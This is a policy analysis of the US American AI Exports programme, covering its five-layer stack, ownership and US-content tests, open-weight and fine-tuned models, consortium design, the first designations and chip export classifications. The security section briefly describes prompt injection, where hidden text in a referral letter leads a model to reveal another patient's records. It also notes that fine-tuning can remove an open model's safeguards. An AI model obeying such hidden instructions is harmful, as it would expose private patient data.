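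On a plain reading, the layer covers the tools and labour that prepare data but not the data itself, so a ready-made set of a million labelled scans would fall outside it. The department might still accept such a dataset, since it promises to interpret the layers generously. A seller would have a better chance if it also offered software to keep the dataset up to date.

Leaving out datasets makes practical sense because the most useful data often belongs to the buyer. Scale AI, an American company that prepares data for AI developers and builds applications for governments, told the department that data "could be sovereign to each country". Its public-service applications in Qatar depend on data that Qataris generate and host. The company has also helped Oman with a national language model and points out that a model trained only on English is unlikely to work as well in Arabic.

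Salesforce similarly describes the data part of its designated package as tools that let AI programs use a customer's data without copying it between systems. If the programme required datasets, a consortium would have to bring data that a foreign health ministry might have no use for, or count the ministry's own records as an American export.

Companies worried less about the wording of Layer 2 than about foreign data laws, which a better definition of the layer would not fix. According to Washington Technology's *Industry calls for US leadership in AI as a democratic imperative* (2025), Anthropic called unclear rules on text and data mining a "key barrier" for American companies abroad. It wanted the programme to work with partner governments on a shared framework for letting computers analyse copyrighted works. OpenAI also asked for more consistent copyright rules. CCIA complained about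 laws that keep data inside a country or force companies to disclose their training data.

The meaning of "American" is least clear for labelling, which can involve a lot of human work. Steptoe classes data pipelines and labelling systems as technology, but a buyer may be paying mainly for people's time. Suppose a Californian company charges $20 million for a labelling project, pays $15 million to workers and contractors in Kenya, and keeps $5 million for its software, American staff and profit. If the department subtracted foreign costs, the project would have 25 per cent US content.

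That figure has no effect on eligibility, because Layer 2 has no minimum US share. A Kenyan company could supply the whole layer, but a Chinese-owned company could not, even if it employed the same workers in Nairobi. An American company's subsidiary in Shanghai could not be a member or subcontractor either, because it is incorporated in China.

Individual freelancers are harder to classify. An American labelling website might pay thousands of people by the task, some of them in China. A freelancer in China arguably has a "principal place of business" there, but the drafters seem to have had companies in mind. The department could still reasonably object if the work involved sensitive records. A hospital, for example, probably cares more about who can see its scans than about which country receives the labelling company's profits.

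### Who has to own the model

For Layer 3, the call requires US persons or entities to own and control at least 51 per cent of any entity that owns the model's intellectual property. No country of concern, or company or national of one, may own or control that entity. The November 2026 export rule removed the separate control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight, but the programme's ownership test still applies.

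A model can pass or fail the test regardless of where the developer built it. If American founders and funds own 49 per cent of a San Francisco start-up and Japanese and Canadian investors own the rest, its model fails, even if every employee works in California. A model from a Paris laboratory that American investors own and control could pass, even if the laboratory did all its work in France.

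The condition on countries of concern is also stricter for model owners than for other layers, at least on paper. For other layers, the call refers to a "majority" voting or equity interest, but for model owners it refers to ownership or control through "a voting or ownership interest". Read very literally, this could disqualify a developer because one Chinese citizen owned a few shares.

The department probably did not intend that result. Salesforce is a listed company, so it almost certainly has some Chinese shareholders, and its designated package includes its own xGen models. The omission could still matter for a developer that was, say, 20 per cent owned by a Chinese investor. A labelling company could have such an investor if the stake did not bring control, but the department might treat a model owner differently.

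The 51 per cent requirement has a different gap, because the call does not define "U.S. entities". It is therefore unclear how far up a chain of ownership a consortium has to look. An American model company fails the requirement if a Japanese group owns it directly, but if the group owns it through an American holding company, its direct owner is a US entity, at least on paper. The call prevents this arrangement for anchor members by excluding any company with a foreign ultimate parent. It has no such rule for model owners, although the government would have a stronger reason to care who ultimately controls the model.

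Layer 3 also covers "AI models and systems", while the ownership test refers only to the intellectual property "for the model". Salesforce's package, for example, includes the Atlas Reasoning Engine, which uses models from Salesforce and other developers to help AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, reason and act. The engine could count as an AI system even though it is separate from the models. If a foreign company sold similar software to run with an American model, the test as written would apply to the model's owner but not clearly to the software's maker.

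Scale AI had asked for a clearer division between models and applications. The executive order already listed them separately, but the call applies different ownership rules to each, which makes the division more important. An application from a South Korean company can fill Layer 5 in any market. A closed South Korean model, one whose developer keeps the weights private, needs a National Champion exception and can then appear only in a package for South Korea. A company that sells a model and an application as one product therefore has a reason to label as much of it as possible an application.

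CCIA wanted the department to add a "service layer" for companies that let other developers use a model through an application programming interface (API), a way for one program to send requests to another. The developer pays for the model's answers and does not need a copy of its weights. The call did not add the layer, but its phrase "products or services for the functions described" seems broad enough to cover API access under Layer 3.

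### Open-weight models

The call makes it easier for open-weight models to meet the US-ownership requirement. If a model's owner is not mostly American, a US-owned company can satisfy the requirement by doing the work needed to include the model in the package, such as deployment, security, support and fine-tuning, which means training the model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to make it better at a particular job. Pillsbury and Simpson Thacher both read the provision this way.

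Suppose a French developer publishes the weights of one model and keeps another closed. The open model could apparently go into a package for Brazil or Vietnam under the American programme if an American company provided the necessary services. The closed model would need a National Champion exception, which would limit it to France.

The difference makes some sense because publishing the weights reduces the developer's control. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications and information agency, explains that developers who release their weights cannot later withdraw access or see how people use them. The French developer could stop providing a closed model as a service, but it cannot switch off a copy that an American company runs for itself in a data centre.

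The American company can control its copy without fully controlling how the model behaves, though. The original developer chose the training data and shaped the answers, and the company may not know about every weakness. Fine-tuning can change the model, but NTIA warns that hostile users can also fine-tune open models to remove their safeguards. Other people may distribute less safe versions even if the company's own copy is secure.

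The exemption covers only the requirement for a mostly American owner. The owner must still be free of control by a country of concern. The call also bans open-weight models from developers that are based in such a country or under its majority ownership or control. Unusually, this ban applies even when the developer plays no part in the consortium. A Chinese laboratory does not become a member or subcontractor when an American company downloads its model, so the general ban on Chinese participants might not cover the model's use.

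The ban applies to "any consortium with open-weight models" from such developers. A cloud company might offer an eligible American model in its export package and Chinese models to other customers. Read literally, the wording could exclude its whole consortium because of those Chinese models. Simpson Thacher reads it more narrowly, as a requirement to leave such models out of the proposal. That reading seems more likely, since the rest of the call is about the package a consortium wants to export.

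Even the narrow reading may be awkward for companies that want to let customers choose among models. Salesforce offers "leading third-party LLMs" (large language models, which produce text) alongside its own. Scale AI told the department that applications should be "model-agnostic", or able to work with different models, because no single model is best at everything. Such an application can switch from one American model to another as they improve, but a foreign ministry that owns it may be able to connect a Chinese model just as easily.

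The call sets no explicit rule about models that a customer adds later. A consortium could promise to offer only eligible models, but preventing a customer from connecting another one would require a contract term or a technical restriction. Either might put off buyers, since Salesforce advertises "model choice" as an attraction of its package. Making sure that the customer starts with a good American model is a more modest goal, but probably a more realistic one.

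### An American product based on a Chinese model

The hardest case is a model developed in China and modified in the United States. Suppose an American company downloads an open-weight Chinese model, fine-tunes it on medical records, and sells the result under a new name while keeping the new weights private. Nobody in China has a role in the sale or can shut the product down.

The company could argue that the ban does not apply. The ban covers open-weight models that companies from countries of concern "developed", but an American company developed this version and did not publish its weights. The company might own all the rights in its changes. If those changes made the model much better at medicine, it would be natural to call the result an American product.

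The arguments for excluding a modified Chinese open-weight model are stronger. Most of what the model can do may still come from the Chinese developer's original training. An open-weight licence also usually lets people use and modify a model without giving them ownership of the original, so the Chinese developer could still own some of the intellectual property in the new version. Because the ownership test applies to "any entity" that owns such rights, it would then exclude the model regardless of who owned the rest.

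The wording on open-weight models supports the same conclusion. The call lists fine-tuning among the services an American company may provide to make someone else's open-weight model "part of the package". If fine-tuning made a model American, a fine-tuned French model would not need this special route, so fine-tuning probably doesn't make a Chinese model American either.

The reverse case is a Chinese company that fine-tunes an American open-weight model and publishes the result. If fine-tuning never makes someone the developer, the result is still American and the ban does not apply. If it always does, the ban covers this model but not a Chinese model fine-tuned by an American company. The department would presumably want to exclude both, so it would have to read "developed" as including any substantial part of the development.

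| Chinese contribution to the product | Likely result under the call |
|---|---|
| Open-weight Chinese model that an American company runs unchanged | Excluded |
| Open-weight Chinese model that an American company fine-tunes | Probably excluded, but the wording does not settle it |
| American open-weight model that a Chinese company fine-tunes and publishes | Probably excluded, but the wording does not settle it |
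| New American model trained partly on answers from a Chinese model | Probably allowed |
| New American model that uses a method from a published Chinese paper | Allowed |

In the fourth case, Chinese work has influenced the model, but the product contains no Chinese weights. Excluding such products would be difficult because developers routinely learn from each other's models and papers. The department would also need a way to tell how much influence was too much.

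A value test like the one for hardware would not resolve the fine-tuned case, because "US content" could mean the American share of development costs or of revenue. In an invented example, the original Chinese model cost $50 million to train and an American company spent $2 million on fine-tuning, so the American share of development costs is about 4 per cent. If the American company then sold the product for $10 million and paid the Chinese developer nothing, the American share of revenue would be 100 per cent.

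The Department of Commerce does not address fine-tuned models in its FAQs. It might not learn that a product has a Chinese base model, because the call requires country-of-concern disclosures for specific products only in Layer 1. Simpson Thacher advises companies to carefully assess their links to Chinese technology. The department could make that assessment much easier by asking each consortium to name every model from which its own models derive, and by stating whether fine-tuning can ever make a Chinese model eligible.

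### Security

Layer 4 covers security and cybersecurity measures for AI models and systems. For the hospital, these might include software that stops a doctor from searching records she has no right to see, protection against theft of the model weights, and a tool that detects malicious instructions hidden in documents. Without such a tool, text hidden in a referral letter could cause the model to reveal another patient's records.

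Some security measures are separate products that a company such as Palo Alto Networks can sell, while others are features of the model, cloud service or application. Salesforce's press release puts "AI models and security" under one heading, although the programme counts them as two layers. Scale AI's version of the stack lists only compute, data, models and applications. The National Foreign Trade Council (NFTC) proposed similar layers, also without a separate one for security.

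CCIA proposed judging every component on three criteria: cybersecurity, how well it works with other components, and how well it handles different kinds of data, such as text and images. Checking the security of every component is useful because a consortium could buy excellent monitoring software for its model and still have patient records leak from a labelling contractor's laptop.

A separate layer is useful too, because it gives the buyer at least one supplier whose job is security. A ministry with few specialists may need a company to watch its systems and respond to an attack. The call combines the two approaches by requiring products or services for Layer 4 and requiring the anchor member to describe the privacy and security measures that protect the package's software and AI systems.

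The largest supplier in the layer has to join the consortium, but built-in features make that supplier harder to identify. In the invented package for a health ministry, a specialist company provided $3 million of monitoring. Suppose the cloud company's price also includes access checks and encryption (scrambling data so that outsiders cannot read it), which would cost $5 million if sold separately. The cloud company is the largest security supplier if those features count; otherwise, the specialist is. The call explains how to value goods and services but not how to divide the price of a bundle.

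The layer also has no minimum level of American ownership, so a British or Israeli company could provide all the security in an American package. Many foreign security companies are good at the work, and some buyers may trust a supplier from their own country more than an American one. But security suppliers often have wide access to a customer's systems, and officials could still reject a particular company as part of their national-security assessment.

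The call names two NIST publications as examples of suitable standards. One, the Cybersecurity Framework, helps an organisation manage its security as a whole. It groups the desired results under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. An organisation can choose its own methods for achieving these results, so the framework works for a small clinic as well as a cloud company.

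NIST Special Publication 800-53B sets minimum groups of safeguards, called baselines, for federal information systems. There is one each for systems whose failure would cause low, moderate or high harm, and another for privacy. If a foreign hospital followed this method, a system that searches patient allergies would probably need stronger safeguards than one that answers questions about visiting hours.

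NIST wrote both publications for information systems in general. Following them helps keep attackers out but does not show whether an AI model gives good answers. A record search could meet every security requirement and still miss a penicillin allergy. The call does not name NIST's separate AI Risk Management Framework, which covers matters such as accuracy and reliability, but the consortium could still use it.

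Under the call, a consortium can use frameworks comparable to the NIST publications, and it does not need an independent audit. But the Department of Commerce lists problems with "cybersecurity architecture or standards alignment" among the possible reasons for refusing designation, so a vague promise to follow good practice could be risky even though there is no fixed pass mark.

Companies also wanted help with standards abroad. CCIA recommended agreements to accept other countries' tests, so that suppliers need not repeat them in every market. Anthropic asked for common standards to help show that AI products work properly and transparently. Scale AI warned that China had gained an advantage in 5G mobile networks by helping to write the standards and then building cheap equipment to meet them. The call's security criterion does little to address this wider competition, since it applies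 only to packages that American consortia already want to sell.

### What counts as an AI application

Applications are the part of the package that most users see. Scale AI's examples are software that speeds up permit approvals and software that helps teach schoolchildren. Salesforce offers ready-made agents for customer service and case management. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for the stack to include agents and enterprise applications, and both seem to fit Layer 5 as written.

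The call sets no minimum amount of AI for an application. The maker of an ordinary accounting program could add a button that summarises an invoice and call the program an AI application for finance. The official definition of AI is broad, and the department has promised to interpret the layers expansively, so neither would do much to exclude it. The main barrier is the national-interest decision, in which officials can refuse a package that does little to promote American AI.

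One possible test is whether the product could still do the job the customer bought it for if the AI were removed. The accounting program would fail the test because it could still keep accounts, while an automated tutor would pass because it would have little left to offer. The hospital's record search is a harder case. Without AI, a keyword search could still find "penicillin", but it might miss a note that described a reaction without naming the drug. The department would have to decide whether the improvement from AI was large enough to matter.

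A price test would be easier to calculate when suppliers charge separately for AI features. Suppose an American company sells a hospital records system for $90 million, including a $5 million AI assistant, and a local company sells an AI scheduling tool for $20 million. If the whole records system counts as an AI application, the American company is the largest Layer 5 supplier and has to join the consortium, but if only the AI features count, the local company is the largest and has to join instead. Companies can also change how they divide a price between AI and other features, so a strict price test would be easy to manipulate.

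I would be wrong to treat all ordinary software as irrelevant, however useful a narrow test might be.

An AI assistant for patient records is of little use without the records system, so a hospital may prefer to buy the two together. The department could allow the combined sale but count only the AI assistant when checking whether the consortium has filled Layer 5.

It is also unclear which layer devices belong to. CCIA wanted a "device layer" for products such as smartphones, industrial sensors, robots and connected vehicles. NFTC asked for applications to include those that run on the user's device, such as an AI PC (a personal computer built to run AI programs locally). The call did not add a device layer, so a consortium would have to decide whether such a product is hardware for Layer 1 or part of an application for Layer 5.

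That choice can change the result of the hardware test. The hypothetical $750 million package had $315 million of US content in Layer 1, or 42 per cent. If the consortium added $100 million of crop-monitoring sensors with 5 per cent US content to that layer, the share would fall to 38 per cent, but it would not change if the consortium counted them as part of an agricultural application. A reasonable rule would put the physical device in Layer 1 and its software in Layer 5, but the call does not require this.

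### Place of manufacture and ownership

The different tests produce different meanings of "American" within the same package.

| Layer | Main test | Minimum US share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware | Where companies create the value | 51 per cent of value for the presumption |
| 2. Data | Whether a supplier is from a country of concern | None |
| 3. Models | Who owns the intellectual property | 51 per cent ownership and control, with an alternative for open-weight models |
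| 4. Security | Whether a supplier is from a country of concern | None |
| 5. Applications | Whether a supplier is from a country of concern | None |

The hardware formula would work poorly for models because dividing a model's value among countries would be largely guesswork. Researchers in three countries might develop a model, train it in a fourth and deliver it from a data centre in a fifth. Ownership is easier to establish, and it bears more directly on who could withdraw the model or change how it works.

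A package can therefore qualify with little American software. Suppose Layers 2 to 5 cost $400 million. An Indian company provides $30 million of data services, an American company $80 million of models, an Israeli company $20 million of security, and companies in the buyer's country $270 million of applications. American-owned companies supply 20 per cent of the value, but these four layers could still meet the ownership rules. The consortium would also need an American anchor member, and officials might decide that the package did too little for the national interest.

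This flexibility suits Scale AI, which argued that the computing hardware probably needs to be American but the data may have to come from local partners. Anthropic described a more thoroughly American stack, with American models and applications running on American chips in data centres operated by trusted US companies. OpenAI wanted foreign partners to have a stake in the American stack, and American companies to have a stake in foreign national champions. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, said that American cloud providers were well placed to lead consortia. Each company's position fits what it sells, but the companies may also sincerely disagree about how to win foreign customers.

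The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, wanted a broad view of the stack so that many kinds of company could take part, according to Washington Technology. The rules for data, security and applications largely allow this. Many foreign governments are asking whether the package can include their own chips, models or applications, according to the Center for Data Innovation, and these rules partly settle this. Local applications are the easiest to include. A local open-weight model needs an American company to support it, while a closed one needs an exception and can be sold through the programme only in its home country. Local chips can be included, but their foreign content makes the 51 per cent hardware test harder to pass.

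## Whether a package must contain every layer

Foreign governments that want American AI often already have part of a stack. One may rent computers from a cloud company under a long contract, another may have paid for a model in its own language, and a third may own a half-empty data centre. The executive order nevertheless calls for American companies to offer all five layers together. Supporters of bundling hope that buyers will run American models on American chips. The alternative is modularity, in which buyers take only the layers they lack.

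### What a bundle is supposed to do

In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball argues for the stack partly by comparison with operating systems. He expects advanced AI to have network effects, which make a product more valuable as more people use it and build on it. His template is OpenAI for Countries, an initiative in which OpenAI works with governments on local AI projects and is trying to set up funds for local start-ups that build on its models. Those start-ups would have a reason to keep using American models, whereas the operator of a data centre full of American chips can switch to a Chinese model fairly easily.

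Bundling was also meant to make choosing easier. If a ministry had to pick one of four suppliers for each of five layers, it would face 1,024 combinations, many of which would not work. Ball imagined a short list of packages instead, with one from Google, one from OpenAI and one from Amazon Web Services that did not favor any model developer.

How well a bundle ties the model to the chips depends on the price and on the terms of any loan. Suppose a government needs $750 million of American servers and a model to run on them. An American model costs $80 million, and a Chinese open-weight model is free. The government values the American model at $30 million more than the Chinese one, and a US-backed loan would save it $60 million in interest. The table shows the cost of each choice after subtracting the loan saving and the extra value of the American model.

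| Choice (invented figures) | Loan available with any model | Loan available only with the American model |
|---|---:|---:|
| American servers and American model | $740m | $740m |
| American servers and Chinese model | $690m | $750m |

The government saves $50 million by choosing the Chinese model if the loan has no conditions, but saves $10 million by choosing the American model if the loan requires it. The condition works only because the loan saves the government more than $50 million. If the loan saved $40 million, the government would do better to refuse it and use the Chinese model.

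The programme sets no such condition on buyers, so a lender would have to add it.

### Buyers who already have part of a stack

A government with a suitable data centre has little reason to buy another. In the invented package from the earlier sections, hardware cost $750 million and the other four layers $400 million. If an American consortium insisted on selling all five layers, the government would have to spend almost three times as much as it needed to, and would probably look for another supplier.

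Whether a partial sale serves the order's aims depends on who supplies the rest of the stack. If the buyer already rents computers from an American cloud company, adding an American model and application gives it a mostly American stack. If the buyer's data centre uses Huawei chips, the same sale at least gives its users American software. Ball worried about selling chips to a government that runs a Chinese model. A model developed in the buyer's own country falls in between, since it takes business from American developers without making the buyer dependent on China.

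Modularity adds technical work, because somebody has to make parts from different suppliers work together. Companies that develop their products jointly may also get better performance. Ball notes that Amazon designs its AI chips together with Anthropic, so Anthropic's models may run better on those chips than a model developed without them in mind. A technology ministry with few engineers might reasonably pay more for a package that somebody else has tested.

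Bundles can also be too large. The Institute for Progress (IFP) cites a one-gigawatt data centre that Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 planned in Kenya, which has reportedly stalled. It recommended smaller deployments where appropriate and wanted officials to look for evidence of lasting demand at the scale a consortium proposed. The Commerce Department went less far and made evidence of buyer interest an optional part of a proposal.

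### Ball's second thoughts

Ball still supports the stack, but he now thinks requiring companies to form consortia was a mistake. The drafters knew that no company, except perhaps Google, could supply every layer alone, so they asked for groups. Ball believes this confused companies more than it helped them.

Ball's main example is Amazon. It works so closely with Anthropic that the two look like a natural consortium. But Amazon's cloud service also offers Amazon's own models and those of Anthropic's competitors, so the company could equally present itself as neutral. Ball saw no reason to make the companies choose. If a country wanted Anthropic's models, it could work out the details with Anthropic, Amazon and the US government.

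Ball's solution was to let individual companies apply. Each would have to show credibly that it could meet the whole five-part definition, using suppliers where necessary, and every company selected would be equally eligible for loans and other support. Ball argued that essentially every plausible applicant already made such arrangements with suppliers when it built data centres abroad. He published this in November 2025, while the International Trade Administration was still asking for comments on how consortia should form and who should belong to them.

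The department kept the consortium requirement in April 2026 but made it much looser than Ball had feared. Under the call for proposals in the Federal Register (2026), a consortium needs no particular legal structure and has no minimum number of members, so a literal reading would allow a consortium of one. One member can supply several layers, and a company can join several consortia in different roles. Amazon could therefore lead one package built around Anthropic's models and another that offered a choice of models.

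The call differs from Ball's proposal mainly in requiring the largest supplier in each layer to be a member. Ball's proposal would let OpenAI apply alone and explain its arrangements with Nvidia, Crusoe and Oracle, whereas the call would require whichever company supplies the most value in Layer 1 to join. But a signed supply contract would show that company's commitment just as well.

The rule is awkward for a package that offers many models. Suppose a cloud company expects customers to spend $40 million on one developer's models and $35 million on another's. The first developer has to join the consortium. If customers end up spending more on the second developer's models, the consortium has the wrong member, although its offer hasn't changed. The call does not specify whether the consortium must then apply again. Ball's approach would avoid the problem, and so would counting the cloud company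 as the supplier of every model it sells.

### Deals that would happen anyway

In June 2026, less than three weeks before applications closed, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) made a different criticism in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*. They wrote that the administration must treat the programme as economic statecraft, meaning the use of economic tools for foreign-policy aims, rather than as "a vehicle for green-lighting deals industry would pursue anyway".

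Economists call this a problem of additionality. Suppose designated consortia announce $10 billion of foreign sales, but $8 billion would have gone ahead without help. The programme has added only $2 billion, though officials could truthfully report $10 billion of supported exports. Any diplomatic time spent on the other $8 billion was largely wasted.

This is a serious problem for Ball's proposal. He liked it partly because companies could use deals they were already making, but those are the deals most likely to happen without government support. His partial answer is that public finance can speed up construction even where the market would eventually build a data centre. Since he expects America's lead to be temporary, he would count an earlier data centre as a gain. But this justifies support only when it makes construction happen sooner, and a company seeking a cheap loan has an incentive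 to claim that it will.

The department had partly addressed the issue in its April Federal Register notice by asking applicants to identify their foreign competitors in each target market. It also expected the case for designation to be stronger where US involvement could "materially influence" a buyer's choice between American technology and technology from a country of concern. A consortium competing with Huawei to supply an undecided ministry fits that description well. However, the department can designate a package for any foreign market.

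The Commerce Department did not change course after the criticism. In its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps of the American AI Exports*, issued on 6 July 2026, it promised to review every application under the criteria it had already published. The statement contains no direct reply to Winter-Levy and Tawil.

Additionality is hard to judge when the department designates a pre-set consortium, because there may not yet be a buyer, and easier to judge later, when the consortium asks for help with a particular sale. Since designation guarantees very little, designating consortia generously does limited harm if officials are stricter with loans and advocacy. The criticism would be stronger if officials treated designation as a reason to support every later deal.

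### Pre-set and on-demand consortia

The department compromised between bundling and modularity by creating two kinds of consortium. It announced both in March 2026 but at first took applications only for the pre-set kind.

| | Pre-set consortium | On-demand consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Layers it must cover | All five | Those the deal requires |
| Foreign opportunity | No buyer needed, but at least one target country or region | A specific opportunity |
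| Role | A standing offer on the menu | A custom-made offer for one deal |
| Applications | 1 April to 30 June 2026 | From 30 November 2026 |
| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, after consulting State, War, Energy and the White House science office | The same |

According to IT之家, both kinds can receive the same types of government support. A company that sells only one layer can therefore qualify for this support if it has a suitable deal.

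The central requirement for an on-demand consortium is that the layers it offers match those the buyer needs. Suppose a health ministry has its own data centre and a pipeline for patient records, but wants a model, security monitoring and a record-search program. The consortium would have to cover Layers 3, 4 and 5. If the ministry later found that its data needed months of cleaning, the deal would also require Layer 2, and the consortium might have to find another supplier.

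It is less clear who has to find the export opportunity. In its March announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce described on-demand consortia as responding to an opportunity "identified by the Program", which suggests that officials find a foreign project and invite companies to compete for it. On the programme's website, the department refers only to a "specific, identified export opportunity". Stan says the route lets companies apply for single deals, which sounds more as though a company could bring its own deal.

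The difference matters for additionality. Officials who start with a foreign government's unmet need have some reason to think their help will change the result. A company that arrives with an almost finished contract may only want faster licensing or cheaper finance. The department could accept both kinds of proposal and still ask the company for evidence that the sale depends on the department's support.

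The April call leaves the detailed on-demand rules to later notices or guidance, so its tests for pre-set consortia do not automatically apply. If the department used them anyway, a package with fewer layers would face fewer tests. The 51 per cent hardware test would not apply to a consortium selling only models and applications, because it would have no Layer 1. A consortium selling only servers would have to consider US content, but nobody would check who owned the model that the buyer ran on them.

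The second result would defeat Ball's main purpose in defining a stack. The department could prevent it by requiring a hardware-only consortium to disclose the intended models, or by attaching a condition to any federal loan. A rule against all hardware-only deals would be too broad, because the buyer might already have an American model.

The review could also be too slow. For pre-set consortia, the department planned to take up to 14 business days to check that a proposal was complete and another 60 days to decide, or about 80 days in total. On the same timetable, an on-demand consortium could miss a foreign tender that closed after two months. Consultation among five parts of the government may be worthwhile for a standing offer, but a small software deal probably needs a quicker review.

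The new route may help some companies that did not make the first list. The department lets unsuccessful pre-set applicants submit revised proposals with an explanation of what has changed. A group whose weak point was data labelling could instead look for a buyer that doesn't need it. Pre-set consortia still have an advantage, because diplomats can offer their packages to buyers who have not yet decided what to buy.

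### The first 33 consortia

On 16 November 2026, the department designated 33 consortia from 78 applications. By the Free Press Journal's count, they have only 19 anchor companies, so the other 14 consortia must be additional packages from companies that already lead one. Ball had worried that a company would have to settle on a single version of its offer, but several did not have to.

The publicly named leaders come from most parts of the stack. Microsoft sells cloud services, models and applications, and IBM sells storage, other hardware and models. Snowflake's main business is data, Palo Alto Networks' is security, and Salesforce is best known for applications. Armada (2026) announced that it had become a "priority team leader", apparently its term for an anchor member. It calls itself a "Sovereign SI Infrastructure company", and its business belongs mainly in Layer 1.

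None of these six companies is primarily a model developer. That may be because cloud and software companies already have the sales staff and contracts to bring other suppliers together, but six companies are too few to show this. The Free Press Journal picked its four examples because Indian American executives lead them, and the remaining anchors could include model developers.

A list of 33 packages is also much longer than the simple menu Ball imagined. Each buyer may see fewer, since not every package will be for every country. Even so, a minister who struggles to choose between cloud companies could also struggle to choose between consortia, especially if one company leads several similar ones. Diplomats will probably have to recommend a shortlist, which would give them considerable influence over who gets the sale.

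Salesforce's package shows that a consortium can come close to the single company Ball wanted. In Stan's account, the package runs on Hyperforce, Salesforce's cloud architecture, on "US infrastructure" (infrastructure in the United States or under US control). Informatica, which Salesforce bought in 2025, handles data governance. AI agents use Salesforce's xGen models and other developers' models through Agentforce, the company's platform for building and running agents.

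If Salesforce also supplies most of the security, it might be the largest supplier in all five layers, and nobody else would have to join. For hardware and models, whether it is the largest depends on how the department counts each supplier's share. Suppose a customer pays Salesforce $50 million for cloud services, and Salesforce passes $30 million to a company that owns the data centres. Salesforce is the largest supplier if the department counts the whole contract as Salesforce's, but if it credits each company only for its own part, the data-centre owner supplies $30 million to Salesforce's $20 million and has to join.

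Suppose customers spend $10 million on Salesforce's xGen models, $9 million on models from one outside developer and $6 million on models from another. Salesforce is the largest single supplier of models, even though the other two companies provide 60 per cent of the value. If customers moved $2 million from xGen to the first outside developer, that developer would overtake Salesforce, with $11 million to its $8 million.

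Salesforce also illustrates the concern about additionality. The company has said that its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. This experience makes it a credible anchor member, but also shows that it can win foreign government customers without designation. Its new status will matter most where a US introduction persuades a government that would not otherwise have bought from it.

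The White House's reported plan for a list of American AI national champions could bring back the idea of choosing individual companies. Such a list would resemble Ball's proposal in that companies would not need to form groups. But it would depart from his aims if the companies did not have to show that they could provide the full stack.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

A week after naming the 33 consortia, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced an agreement with Qatar that covers only one part of Layer 1. The department agreed to authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centres that American companies operate in Qatar.

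The announcement describes strict conditions on physical and remote access to the chips, and "know your customer" checks, which require a supplier to establish who its customers are. The Bureau of Industry and Security will monitor compliance. These security conditions differ from the security products or services in Layer 4 of an export package. The announcement mentions no requirement to buy American data services, models or applications.

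It does not present the agreement as part of the export programme either. Qatar needed permission to receive the chips, which an agreement between governments could provide without a consortium. A similar sale might fit the on-demand route, since a buyer that wanted only hardware would need a consortium covering only Layer 1.

Even a chip agreement depends on much more than chips. The department valued the exports at "tens of billions of dollars". If that means at least $20 billion for the full 300,000 chips, the average is at least about $67,000 per chip. The chips may be expensive, or the total may include servers and other equipment. If installed in Nvidia's 72-accelerator Blackwell racks, 300,000 accelerators would need about 500 megawatts before cooling and other overheads.

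American operators will run up to two-thirds of the chips, which gives the United States some influence over how customers use them but does not by itself determine which models those customers choose. QAI's share is closer to the case Ball feared, because the announced terms would let a foreign company run Chinese models on American chips. There is no evidence that QAI plans to do so, and American companies may win its business. Scale AI, for example, already supplies applications for Qatari public services.

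Requiring QAI to use only American models would probably have been excessive, particularly if Qatar wanted to develop models in Arabic. A narrower condition could have kept models from countries of concern off the 100,000 chips while letting Qatar use its own. That would have served the stack's main purpose without making Qatar buy all five layers.

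## How export controls divide the same technology

An exporter starts with the Commerce Control List, because the five layers do not show whether a shipment to a foreign data centre needs a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) describes items on the list by what they are and how well they perform.

Each entry on the list has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. Advanced AI chips are 3A090, where 3 means electronics, A means equipment and components, and 090 identifies the entry. Numbers for computers start with a 4. A D as the second character means software, and an E means technology, roughly the knowledge needed to make or use something. For example, the design software that the US government restricted for a few weeks in 2025 was 3D991.

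Some of the descriptions are very detailed. In December 2024 the bureau updated its definition of an "advanced-node" chip, which it uses to restrict supplies to certain chip factories. According to Holland & Knight (2024), the definition includes flash-memory chips with 128 or more layers of memory cells, and working-memory chips whose cells each take up less than 0.0019 square micrometres. A consortium would not need to know either threshold to win designation for a five-layer package.

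### Chips and the computers that contain them

Whether a chip falls under 3A090 depends mainly on two measurements:

**Total processing performance (TPP) = trillions of operations per second × length of each operation in bits**

**Performance density = TPP ÷ chip area in square millimetres**

If a chip can process numbers of several bit lengths, its total processing performance (TPP) is the highest value that any of those lengths gives. Nvidia's H100 accelerator performs up to 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the thresholds.

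| Entry | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100's TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so its density does not matter, but density can affect how a slower chip is classified. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 5 and falls under 3A090.b. If the manufacturer fits the same circuits into 600 square millimetres, the density rises to 6.7 and the chip moves to 3A090.a, although it calculates no faster. Without a density test, a customer could buy two small chips just below the 4,800 threshold instead of one large chip above it.

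The bureau has already had to change its measurements once. Its first rules, in 2022, relied partly on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips. A designer could have met that limit by slowing the connection without reducing the chip's calculating power. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes how performance density replaced that test a year later.

The entry also distinguishes chips by purpose. A chip that its maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, such as one for a gaming computer, falls outside 3A090.a and 3A090.b unless its TPP reaches 4,800. Paragraph 3A090.c covers high-bandwidth memory.

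ECCN 4A090 covers computers, circuit boards and other assemblies that contain the chips in 3A090.a or 3A090.b. A single H100 brings a server under it. Some servers belong to another entry because of other features, such as encryption. Those entries have a paragraph ending in ".z" for products that also contain a listed chip, so the AI controls still apply to them.

A foreign-made 3A090 chip that is subject to US export controls remains subject to them after a foreign company builds it into a server (National Law Review, 2026). Under the 51 per cent test, an accelerator made in Taiwan may have no US content if only physical production counts. Its owner may still need a US licence to move it between foreign countries, because it was made using American technology.

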